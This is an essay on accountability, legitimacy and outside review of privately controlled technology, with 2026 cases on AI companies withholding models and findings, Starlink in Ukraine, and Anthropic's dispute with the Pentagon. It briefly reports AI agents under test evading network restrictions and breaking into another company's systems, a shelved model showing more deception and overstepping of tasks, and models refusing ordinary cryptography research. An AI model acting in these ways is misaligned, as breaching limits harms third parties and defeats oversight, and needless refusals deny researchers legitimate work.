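# Private Control of Powerful Technology: Accountability, Legitimacy and Outside Review

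## What control, review, accountability and legitimacy mean

Private companies make and run much of the technology that many people depend on, including medicines, airliners, power stations, satellite links and general-purpose AI models. The company that owns such a product can often decide to release it, withhold it, or switch it off for some or all customers. Any of these choices can harm people who had no part in the decision. For example, a hospital may lose a tool overnight, or people may live beside a reactor that its owner thinks is safe enough. This raises the question of who may challenge the company's decision and who may reverse it.

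Lawyers and political theorists have long studied control, review, accountability and legitimacy, mostly with governments in mind, but people confuse the terms in ordinary debate. Publishing a safety report doesn't make a company accountable, and having a product that works well doesn't make it legitimate, though people use the words this way.

### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, gives a usefully narrow definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and the forum is the person or body to whom the actor must answer, such as a court, regulator, parliament or board. The actor must first tell the forum what it did and justify it. The forum can then ask questions, dispute the answers and pass judgement. Finally,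 the actor may face consequences.

Scholars have argued about whether that last stage belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it, arguing that the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences can be fines, criminal penalties, a ruined reputation, or the forum's veto of the decision. Someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually exposes a failing and leaves it to parliament to act.

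Suppose a company sells an AI model that hospital pharmacies use to check doses. In a public safety report, it states that the model misses one in five hundred dangerous drug combinations. Anyone can read the report, but a pharmacist who asks which drugs the company left out of its tests has no right to an answer, and nobody can demand the raw results. If the true rate turns out to be one in fifty, nobody at the company has to face any consequences. The company has voluntarily completed part of the first stage of accountability, providing information, and has gone no further. If a health regulator could summon its managers, demand the test records and suspend the product, the same report would become part of an accountability relationship.

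The line is less clear than it looks in the example. Bovens allows a journalist to be a forum and counts bad publicity as a consequence, so a published report can contribute to real accountability if a journalist or other forum reads it. But the company in the example has no obligation to report. It chose what to include and may choose not to publish a report next year.

People also use "accountability" more loosely, as a compliment. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates accountability as a virtue, meaning a general readiness to behave openly and fairly, from accountability as a mechanism, meaning the arrangement with a forum. Politicians like to invoke the virtue. According to a survey that Bovens cites, members of the US Congress proposed between 50 and 70 bills with "accountability" in the title in each two-year term between 2001 and 2006, and most of those bills hardly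 used the word again. A company can sincerely have the virtue while no mechanism binds it, and then no one can be sure how it will behave after its sincere managers leave.

An organisation can be accountable to the wrong forum. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) gives the example of the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people whose lives its loans change. Its defenders and critics talk past each other about accountability because they have different forums in mind. The same confusion can arise with companies. A board that can dismiss the chief executive over a bad quarter is a forum with real sanctions, but it may have no interest in the people who live beside the company's reactor.

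Lechterman also argues that a forum can check conduct against an agreed standard but cannot supply the standard itself. This is a difficulty for new technologies, where people often disagree about how much risk is acceptable and who should decide.

### Legitimacy

That disagreement is about the right to decide, usually called legitimacy. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006), an essay on bodies such as the World Trade Organization, distinguishes two senses of the word. In the moral sense, an institution is legitimate if it has the right to rule, which means to make rules and try to secure compliance by penalizing violations, rewarding compliance, or both. In the sociological sense, it is legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. "Public acceptance" is a plainer term for the second sense, and using it allows "legitimacy" to refer only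 to the moral question of whether anyone is justified in holding and using power over others.

People may accept a company's power because they have never heard of it, or resent a regulator that has every right to act, so whether people accept power is a separate question from whether it is justified. Abiri (2026) writes about acceptance in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, agrees with the philosopher Seth Lazar that AI systems already govern, and treats social media as a warning. The platforms gave far more people a way to speak and organise, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. Meta responded by setting up its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on what users may post. Abiri argues that such procedures can justify how a company uses its power over speech but cannot explain why it should have that power. This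 argument is about what the public will accept, but it seems at least as strong as a moral argument, since a fair hearing before a judge appointed by the ruler does little to show that the ruler ought to rule.

Legality is also different from legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international body is legitimate simply because states lawfully agreed to create it, since many of those states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. A company may be acting legally simply because no legislature has yet passed a law covering what it does.

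Buchanan and Keohane count good results toward an institution's legitimacy. An institution loses much of its claim to rule if it fails to deliver the benefits used to justify it, or if it performs far worse than a feasible alternative. They also require that it not persist in serious injustice, that its conduct roughly match its professed aims and procedures, and that outsiders can get the information they need to challenge it, including over which forums it answers to. They deliberately set this standard below full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support. An institution that meets the standard but has obvious flaws should be reformed rather than rejected. Buchanan and Keohane were writing about institutions created by states, so applying their test to a private company takes an extra step. A company also starts from a weaker position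 because no treaty created it.

Philosophers in the republican tradition hold an ideal of non-domination, on which people are free to the extent that nobody has unchecked power over them. On this view, unchecked power is a worry even when its results are good. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, slaves whose kindly master leaves them alone are still unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies the idea to technology companies, whose power over the public can make people unfree even when the companies don't use it.

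### Forms of review

Outside review means that someone the company neither employs nor controls examines its decision. Forms of outside review differ in how much the reviewer sees and what they can do about it.

Disclosure is the weakest form of regulation. The law makes a company publish what it knows about the risks of its product, and leaves the public to act on it. Ogus (2001), in *Regulatory Institutions and Structures*, explains that disclosure rules are attractive because they are cheap to run, officials need not work out how much safety is enough, and buyers can still choose a cheaper, riskier product. Disclosure works badly when the people at risk are not the buyers, when the information is too complicated for most readers, or when a mistake can be fatal.

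An audit goes further because the auditor sees what the public cannot. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In such an audit, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verifies a company's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret, and because companies that assess themselves have a poor record in other industries. They grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest of four levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception,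 which nobody yet knows how to do for an AI company. Several of the authors work at organisations that already test AI models, so they have a stake in the proposal, but the point about secrecy holds regardless. Auditors can usually only report what they find, and someone else has to act on it.

Inspectors have legal authority. Under what Ogus calls mandatory standards, a company may start an activity without permission but commits an offence if it falls below the standard, and officials check whether it complies. Inspectors' powers vary widely. Bank supervisors have an unusually full set, which *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes as a ladder that runs from a question to a warning, then an order, and finally the power to freeze a product, block a dividend or withdraw the bank's licence. The strongest of these amount to stop authority, a recognised power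 to prevent or halt an activity rather than advise against it. Supervisors don't always use the powers they have. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers and voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Under prior approval, an activity is forbidden until a reviewer permits it, as with new medicines, so delay or doubt counts against the company instead of in its favour. Ogus is wary of this approach because officials must scrutinise every application, everyone waits for the benefits in the meantime, and established firms can use the licence to keep out competitors. The benefit of requiring approval must therefore be very large, and Ogus identifies two situations in which it might be. The first is when failure would be so catastrophic, or people fear it so much, that punishing the company afterwards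 is a poor substitute for prevention, as with nuclear accidents. The second is when quality has too many aspects to write down as an enforceable rule, so someone has to judge case by case.

Liability after harm comes at the end of this scale but does not fit it neatly. A court can force a company to hand over documents, answer questions and pay, which makes it a stronger forum than most auditors. But liability applies only after the harm is done, and it prevents harm only to the extent that companies fear it. Ogus adds that people sue only when they expect to gain more than the case will cost them. A small loss to each of a million people may therefore lead to no lawsuit, and where the technology is complex, victims may be unable to prove what caused their loss.

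### Independence, capture and delegated review

All of this assumes that the reviewer is free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. NASA sets a demanding standard of independence. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, a separate team with its own managers and budget reviews software whose failure could endanger astronauts. They suggest judging any reviewer by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took millions from the energy company Enron and signed off on its accounts, and both firms collapsed. Because the audited company commonly pays the auditor, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of every financial tie, standard terms so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also call for other ways of paying auditors.

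A formally independent reviewer can still be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss have tried to make this charge harder to bring loosely. In their definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces, regulation is captured when the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards its own. Because the definition requires intent and a pattern, a single regulatory failure is not enough to show capture. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a columnist whom Carpenter and Moss quote called the US offshore drilling regulator a "rubber stamp for BP". That may well have been right, but the disaster alone is equally consistent with too few staff or with error. Carpenter, in ProMarket,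 concedes that "the public interest" is hard to define, suggests inferring it from the statutes that the regulator is meant to carry out, and treats capture as a matter of degree.

With delegated review, a regulator lets the company's own staff carry out official checks. Much of Ogus's case for self-regulation by professions applies here, because insiders know the technology better, find problems more cheaply, and keep up when methods change. The objection to self-regulation applies too, since the person signing for the public is still paid by the company, and this conflict of interest is more serious when outsiders bear the risk. Delegated review differs from capture because a regulator may choose it openly and for good reasons, but in doing so it may lose the ability to tell whether the checks are any good.

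### Control

A company could face audits, inspections and courts and still do something irreversible before any of them acted. Rosenbacke and colleagues address this problem in their definition of control. For them, an action is under control only if particular, known people or bodies are really able to notice that something is seriously wrong, object to the decision, and stop or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people must also answer for failing to use that ability. Under this definition, warning, auditing and publishing do not amount to control, and a decision that nobody can undo can be controlled only beforehand.

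They then distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or shut down a system. Institutional control requires people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be shut down. Both are necessary, because an off switch protects nobody if everyone with access to it is afraid to use it, and even a fully independent supervisor can't stop a system that cannot be shut down.

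Older writing on accountability tends to leave out time as a condition. Between May and July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that this two-month delay occurred inside a single company with full access to its own records. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and their proposals for AI remain untested, but the definition does not depend on those proposals.

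It also fits imperfectly with Bovens, who treats accountability as mainly retrospective and as one of several kinds of control. A minister who could shut down a product by decree, without hearing the company, would have control, but the company would not have given an account to anyone. A public inquiry after a disaster may extract a full account, and even end careers, when it is too late to prevent the harm. A company can therefore be subject to control without accountability, or the reverse, which is a reason to ask about them separately, in four questions that apply equally to drug makers and AI developers.

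The answer to "who decides?" should be a person or body with defined authority. In a large organisation, that answer can be surprisingly hard to get, because a decision passes through so many people that none of them quite made it.

Who can see? Here it matters which outsiders get information that the company would rather not publish, and whether they can ask for more.

Advising a company or publishing findings about it does not count as the power to stop it. A legal power to stop it counts for more if its holder has used or at least tested that power, and can act before the damage is done.

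Accountability means that someone must explain a decision afterwards to a forum that can impose consequences. It matters a great deal whether that forum represents the company's investors or the people the decision put at risk.

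## AI companies that withheld capabilities in 2026

Three times in 2026, leading American AI developers withheld something they could have sold or published. In April Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at breaking into software, and gave it only to organisations it had picked. In September news came out that OpenAI had shelved a model that fell short of the company's own standards. In December the two companies announced that they had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not tell the public which parts were weak. Each decision was cautious, but most of the people it affected had no way to check or challenge it.

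### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. The model is particularly good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let attackers in. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as the software developer Simon Willison relays in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic published a 244-page model card describing the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first model card for a model it was not selling.

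Only members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme could use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic chose them because billions of people depend on the infrastructure they look after, and it wanted to give their defenders a head start. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the programme began with nearly 50 partners and that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

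The principle is sensible, but it leaves a lot to judgement. A regional hospital network and a maker of water pump controllers also run or supply systems that people depend on. Any such organisation outside the programme had to hope that a participant would find flaws in its systems and report them. Small security companies also faced a commercial problem, since some of their largest competitors now had a tool that they couldn't buy. It is also unclear who would answer for a bad choice of partner. Anthropic wrote, "We formed Project Glasswing because of capabilities we've observed," but "we" could mean anyone from a product team to the board.

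Outsiders disagreed about whether the restriction was justified. Willison thought it sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare before such abilities spread. A security expert quoted by the Washington Examiner dismissed Anthropic's warnings about its own AI as "pure hype", and *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) described a company presenting itself as the only responsible one in its industry. Testing the model was the surest way to settle the argument, but that required access from Anthropic.

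The US government later intervened by placing export controls on a successor, Mythos 5, which became unavailable to customers for a time. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, after Anthropic added more safeguards. Officials could take the model away from people already using it, but they could not grant access, so a software maker that wanted it still had to ask Anthropic.

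### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This time the worry was what the model might do by itself, and the company withheld it from every customer.

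There are good reasons to think OpenAI's caution was genuine. Shelving a model costs money, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks earlier that summer, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, and held back certain larger training runs for longer, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. It restarted one of the large runs on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. The company had introduced an evaluation for the earlier GPT-6 Astra that could block a model even from internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

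But OpenAI controlled the standard, the tests and the verdict. Jain explained the decision publicly, but that does not establish who had the final say. If the company had instead decided that its standard was too strict and lowered it just enough for the model to pass, the same people would have made that decision on the same private evidence. Customers would have heard only that a new model had passed its safety tests. The caution in September depended on who was in charge and what they believed that month, much as the slaves in the republican example depended on their master staying kind.

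In August 2026, OpenAI paused some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both decisions may have been right, since the companies had different models and safeguards. But each company was assessing its own safety, and the public had no common standard for comparing their assessments.

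### The cryptography announcement

The third decision was to withhold research findings. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography used on the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this without the dates. The statement does not identify the people who made these decisions.

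AI companies had been talking privately with the US government since the summer, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The talks involved the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American communications and breaks other countries' codes. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It attributed part of the urgency to discoveries by AI companies but gave no details. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, responded publicly that "we were briefed on something", in a post that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

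Markets reacted before anyone had explained much. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to establish ownership, fell about 13% on 3 December and touched $50,926, its lowest price since August 2024. An analyst quoted in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) attributed much of the selling to the NSA's call. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, put the losses across cryptocurrencies at $200 billion. People speculated online that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from exposure. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, blames the lack of detail for the speculation and calls the disclosure process "messy and confusing". An unrelated Anthropic paper on theoretical weaknesses in post-quantum standards, published two days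 before the NSA's warning, added to the confusion.

The best outside evidence came from Britain. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but that there was no immediate threat and people should not worry about their bank accounts. This confirmation counts for a lot because neither company employs Whitehouse, but the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and said that questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The public therefore had confirmation that the weaknesses existed, but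 no independent view on whether the secrecy was justified.

The public also could not tell how quickly it was reasonable to act. The British agency kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned their own move for several years away, but brought it forward to the first half of 2027. Both timetables could be sensible, because a company whose models can find such weaknesses may have special reasons to hurry. To choose between them, an outsider would need the information that everyone involved was withholding.

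It is unclear whether anyone could have overruled the companies. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this line of research, and that it is uncertain whether all of them did. The NSA has disputed reports of such a request and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A request that companies can decline doesn't give the government authority to stop them. But VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime". If so, someone outside the companies did have the power to stop them, but the public couldn't see who was using it or on what grounds.

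### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers already have a way to handle dangerous knowledge, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details so that users understand why they should update and other experts can check the work. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker that could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to fix it quickly.

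The December case resembles one from 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Kaminsky secretly told the main software makers, and they released fixes on the same day in July. He then asked people to wait a month for the details, which he planned to give at a conference. Some experts suspected he was exaggerating, but one of them, Thomas Ptacek, publicly withdrew his objection after Kaminsky explained the flaw to him in private. The details leaked within two weeks, which shows how hard such secrets are to keep, but the fixes were already available.

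Project Glasswing fits the practice of coordinated disclosure fairly well for individual flaws: a partner finds a flaw and someone fixes it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* identifies verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. But coordinated disclosure has no rule for deciding who may use a tool that finds thousands of flaws.

The December announcement followed the first half of the practice, with an early private report and time for defenders to act, but the companies gave no date for publication. They had a reason, since no single maker can fix a mathematical weakness and replacing cryptography across the internet takes years. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so even a full replacement would not protect messages they had already copied. Publishing after 90 days would be reckless, but the companies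 could have committed to publish once a certain share of systems had switched to new cryptography, or to let an independent panel decide when it was safe.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other cryptographic findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic seems to withhold only dangerous findings, which is reasonable, but it decides for itself which findings are dangerous.

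### Discretion and review

One argument for leaving these decisions to the companies is that a company can publish a withheld finding later but can't take back a published one, and attackers may learn to use it before defenders finish replacing any affected systems. The company's researchers also know the finding best, and every additional person who sees it could leak it. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and calls the quiet cooperation between the companies and the government "smart, proactive thinking".

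This is a strong argument against publishing but a much weaker one against review. Kaminsky convinced a sceptic without telling the public anything. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that some cryptographic claims are easy to check, because anyone with the code can run a complete attack and see whether it works. Subtler results are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts may still need to confirm that it proves the claimed result. In either case, a few independent cryptographers working under strict secrecy could tell the public whether the companies had described the danger fairly. British officials came close to doing this, although they answer to a government that shares secrets with the NSA.

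Outside review also matters because the companies had money at stake. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026) points out that Anthropic announced the expansion of Project Glasswing one day after disclosing its plans to sell shares. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times in December that AI companies profit from public alarm about their work. Parekh (2026), in *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic*, is inclined to disagree, but notes that Anthropic's stock jumped on 30 November, the day a false rumour spread that AI had broken the encryption behind much of online banking. The British confirmation makes it hard to dismiss the December findings as hype, but when a real danger is also good for business, the company's word is poor evidence of how large the danger is.

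Anyone who knew on 1 December what the NSA would announce the next day could also have made a lot of money by betting against bitcoin. This is a problem even if nobody did it, because the public had no list of the employees, officials and business partners who knew. The NSA's own interest is probably a more serious problem. For some period before its warning, the NSA, which breaks codes, knew about weaknesses in systems that other governments and their citizens still trusted. It may have spent that time only on preparing the warning. But the companies also consulted it about what to disclose and when, and it had its own reasons to prefer silence.

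The decision to withhold soon affected people who had not asked for the findings. In the joint statement, the companies argued against slowing legitimate research and announced new safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Three days later, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs wrote that AI models were refusing to help his colleagues with ordinary academic work, including some that the same models would readily have helped with weeks earlier. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but fears that the restrictions could strangle independent research in cryptography, which the NSA has tried to do at various points over the past half-century. The restrictions also make it harder to check claims like the one made in December, because academic cryptographers are among the few people outside the companies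 and the intelligence agencies who could do so.

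## Starlink in Ukraine and Claude at the Pentagon

Armies now depend on technology that private companies run, and those companies sometimes object to how armies want to use it. In September 2022 Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused to let Ukraine use the company's Starlink satellite internet service for an attack near Crimea. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human involvement. Critics said both companies were taking military decisions away from elected governments. The charge is more convincing against SpaceX, mainly because the two companies differed in what they were technically able to do once fighting had begun.

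### How SpaceX controls coverage

Starlink users connect to satellites in low orbit through a small dish called a terminal. Ukraine began using the service within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and its army came to rely on it to communicate between units, aim artillery and fly drones.

SpaceX can restrict Starlink by area or by terminal. The network divides the ground into cells, and the company can turn service on or off in each one, which is called geofencing. Each terminal also has its own identity, so SpaceX can cut off one while nearby terminals stay connected, or let selected terminals work where others can't. It makes these changes remotely, without the user's cooperation. A soldier whose connection drops may not know whether the cause is Russian jamming, a fault or a decision by SpaceX.

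### Crimea and Kherson

Walter Isaacson first described the Crimea refusal in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023). The book says Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast, and Ukrainian drone submarines heading for the Russian fleet lost their connection and washed ashore. Isaacson corrected this within days of the Washington Post publishing an extract. Coverage near Crimea was already off. The Ukrainians thought it was on and asked Musk to enable it for the attack, but he refused. Isaacson said he had mistakenly believed that Musk set the policy that night, when Musk now said it was older.

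The correction matters because cutting off a service during an attack is worse than declining to extend it. But the correction relies heavily on Musk's own account of when the policy began.

Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions on Crimea meant SpaceX needed US government approval to operate there, and that he would have obeyed an order from the president. If that is right, Washington could have overruled the refusal, though Kyiv could not. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote that the refusal let the ships escape and go on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

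In July 2025, Reuters's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* made a more serious allegation. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk told a senior engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian forces were advancing. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Reuters reported that troops lost communications, drones went dark and artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official said an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk had earlier denied ever cutting service in this way. Both the Reuters report and Musk's account of Crimea could be true, because they concern different places. No court or public inquiry has settled either account.

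SpaceX gave up some of its control in 2023, when the Pentagon signed a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. The New York Times reported in *Elon Musk's Unmatched Power in the Stars* (2023) that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they worked. Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals at the time, so the deal protected certain missions but left most users dependent on SpaceX.

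It also moved power to Washington, which had its own interests. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for access to its minerals. Musk called the report false. The following month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse without Starlink, and then promised never to turn it off, though Ukraine has no obvious way to enforce that promise.

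By early 2026 the Ukrainian government had more say over who could use Starlink in the country. Russian forces had been fitting Starlink terminals to attack drones, and in February SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals. Any others in Ukraine stopped working. SpaceX still operates the system that connects terminals and cuts them off.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

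US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Those terms were in force when the Pentagon granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

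In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A supplier is well placed to say how reliable its product is. It can also decline to help with surveillance, but it has no special standing to decide that the country's surveillance law is out of date.

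The Pentagon held that limits on what the military does should come from the law, not from suppliers. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act. Hegseth said that law could compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

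Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In his statement he accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

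The formal designation followed on 3 March. Congress created supply-chain designations to keep out suppliers who might sabotage government systems, for example by hiding malicious code in them. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The Pentagon instead used two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so two courts judged much the same events.

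Government lawyers later described the ban much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that military contractors could keep using Claude for their other work. By then, over a hundred corporate customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

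### The California ruling

Lin, a judge in the Northern District of California, suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on most of the case on 27 August. The court held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their posts. In its own four-page risk memo, the Pentagon said that the danger had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

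Officials also behaved as if they didn't believe the warning. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo, emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, the model with unusual hacking abilities. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

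The memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Evidence in court contradicted this, and the government did not rebut it. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The Pentagon must test and approve a new version before it replaces the old one. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

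Lin found serious faults in the procedure too. The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, which violated the company's right to due process. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. The statute also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no sign that anyone had. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, provided it did so lawfully.

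### The appeals ruling

Anthropic challenged the parallel designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

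Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before anyone installs it. These had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority thought this gave the Pentagon reasonable doubts about whether Claude would perform when needed.

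The wording of the statute before the D.C. Circuit helped the government. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit statute refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt its use. That wording could cover an openly stated restriction if "manipulate" doesn't imply bad intent. The statute also allows an agency to delay notice in urgent national security cases, and the majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the decision.

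On free speech, the majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the designation harmed it, but found that the advocacy had not caused the designation. The law professor Eugene Volokh quotes the majority's reasoning in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon responded by giving it contracts. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January, and acted only once Anthropic refused the contract term.

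This timeline is good evidence that the refusal mattered. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the president would order agencies with no military role to stop as well, or why Hegseth would forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with the company. The California case concerned those wider orders, while the appeals court was reviewing a narrower designation, so the rulings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, although they do conflict on motive.

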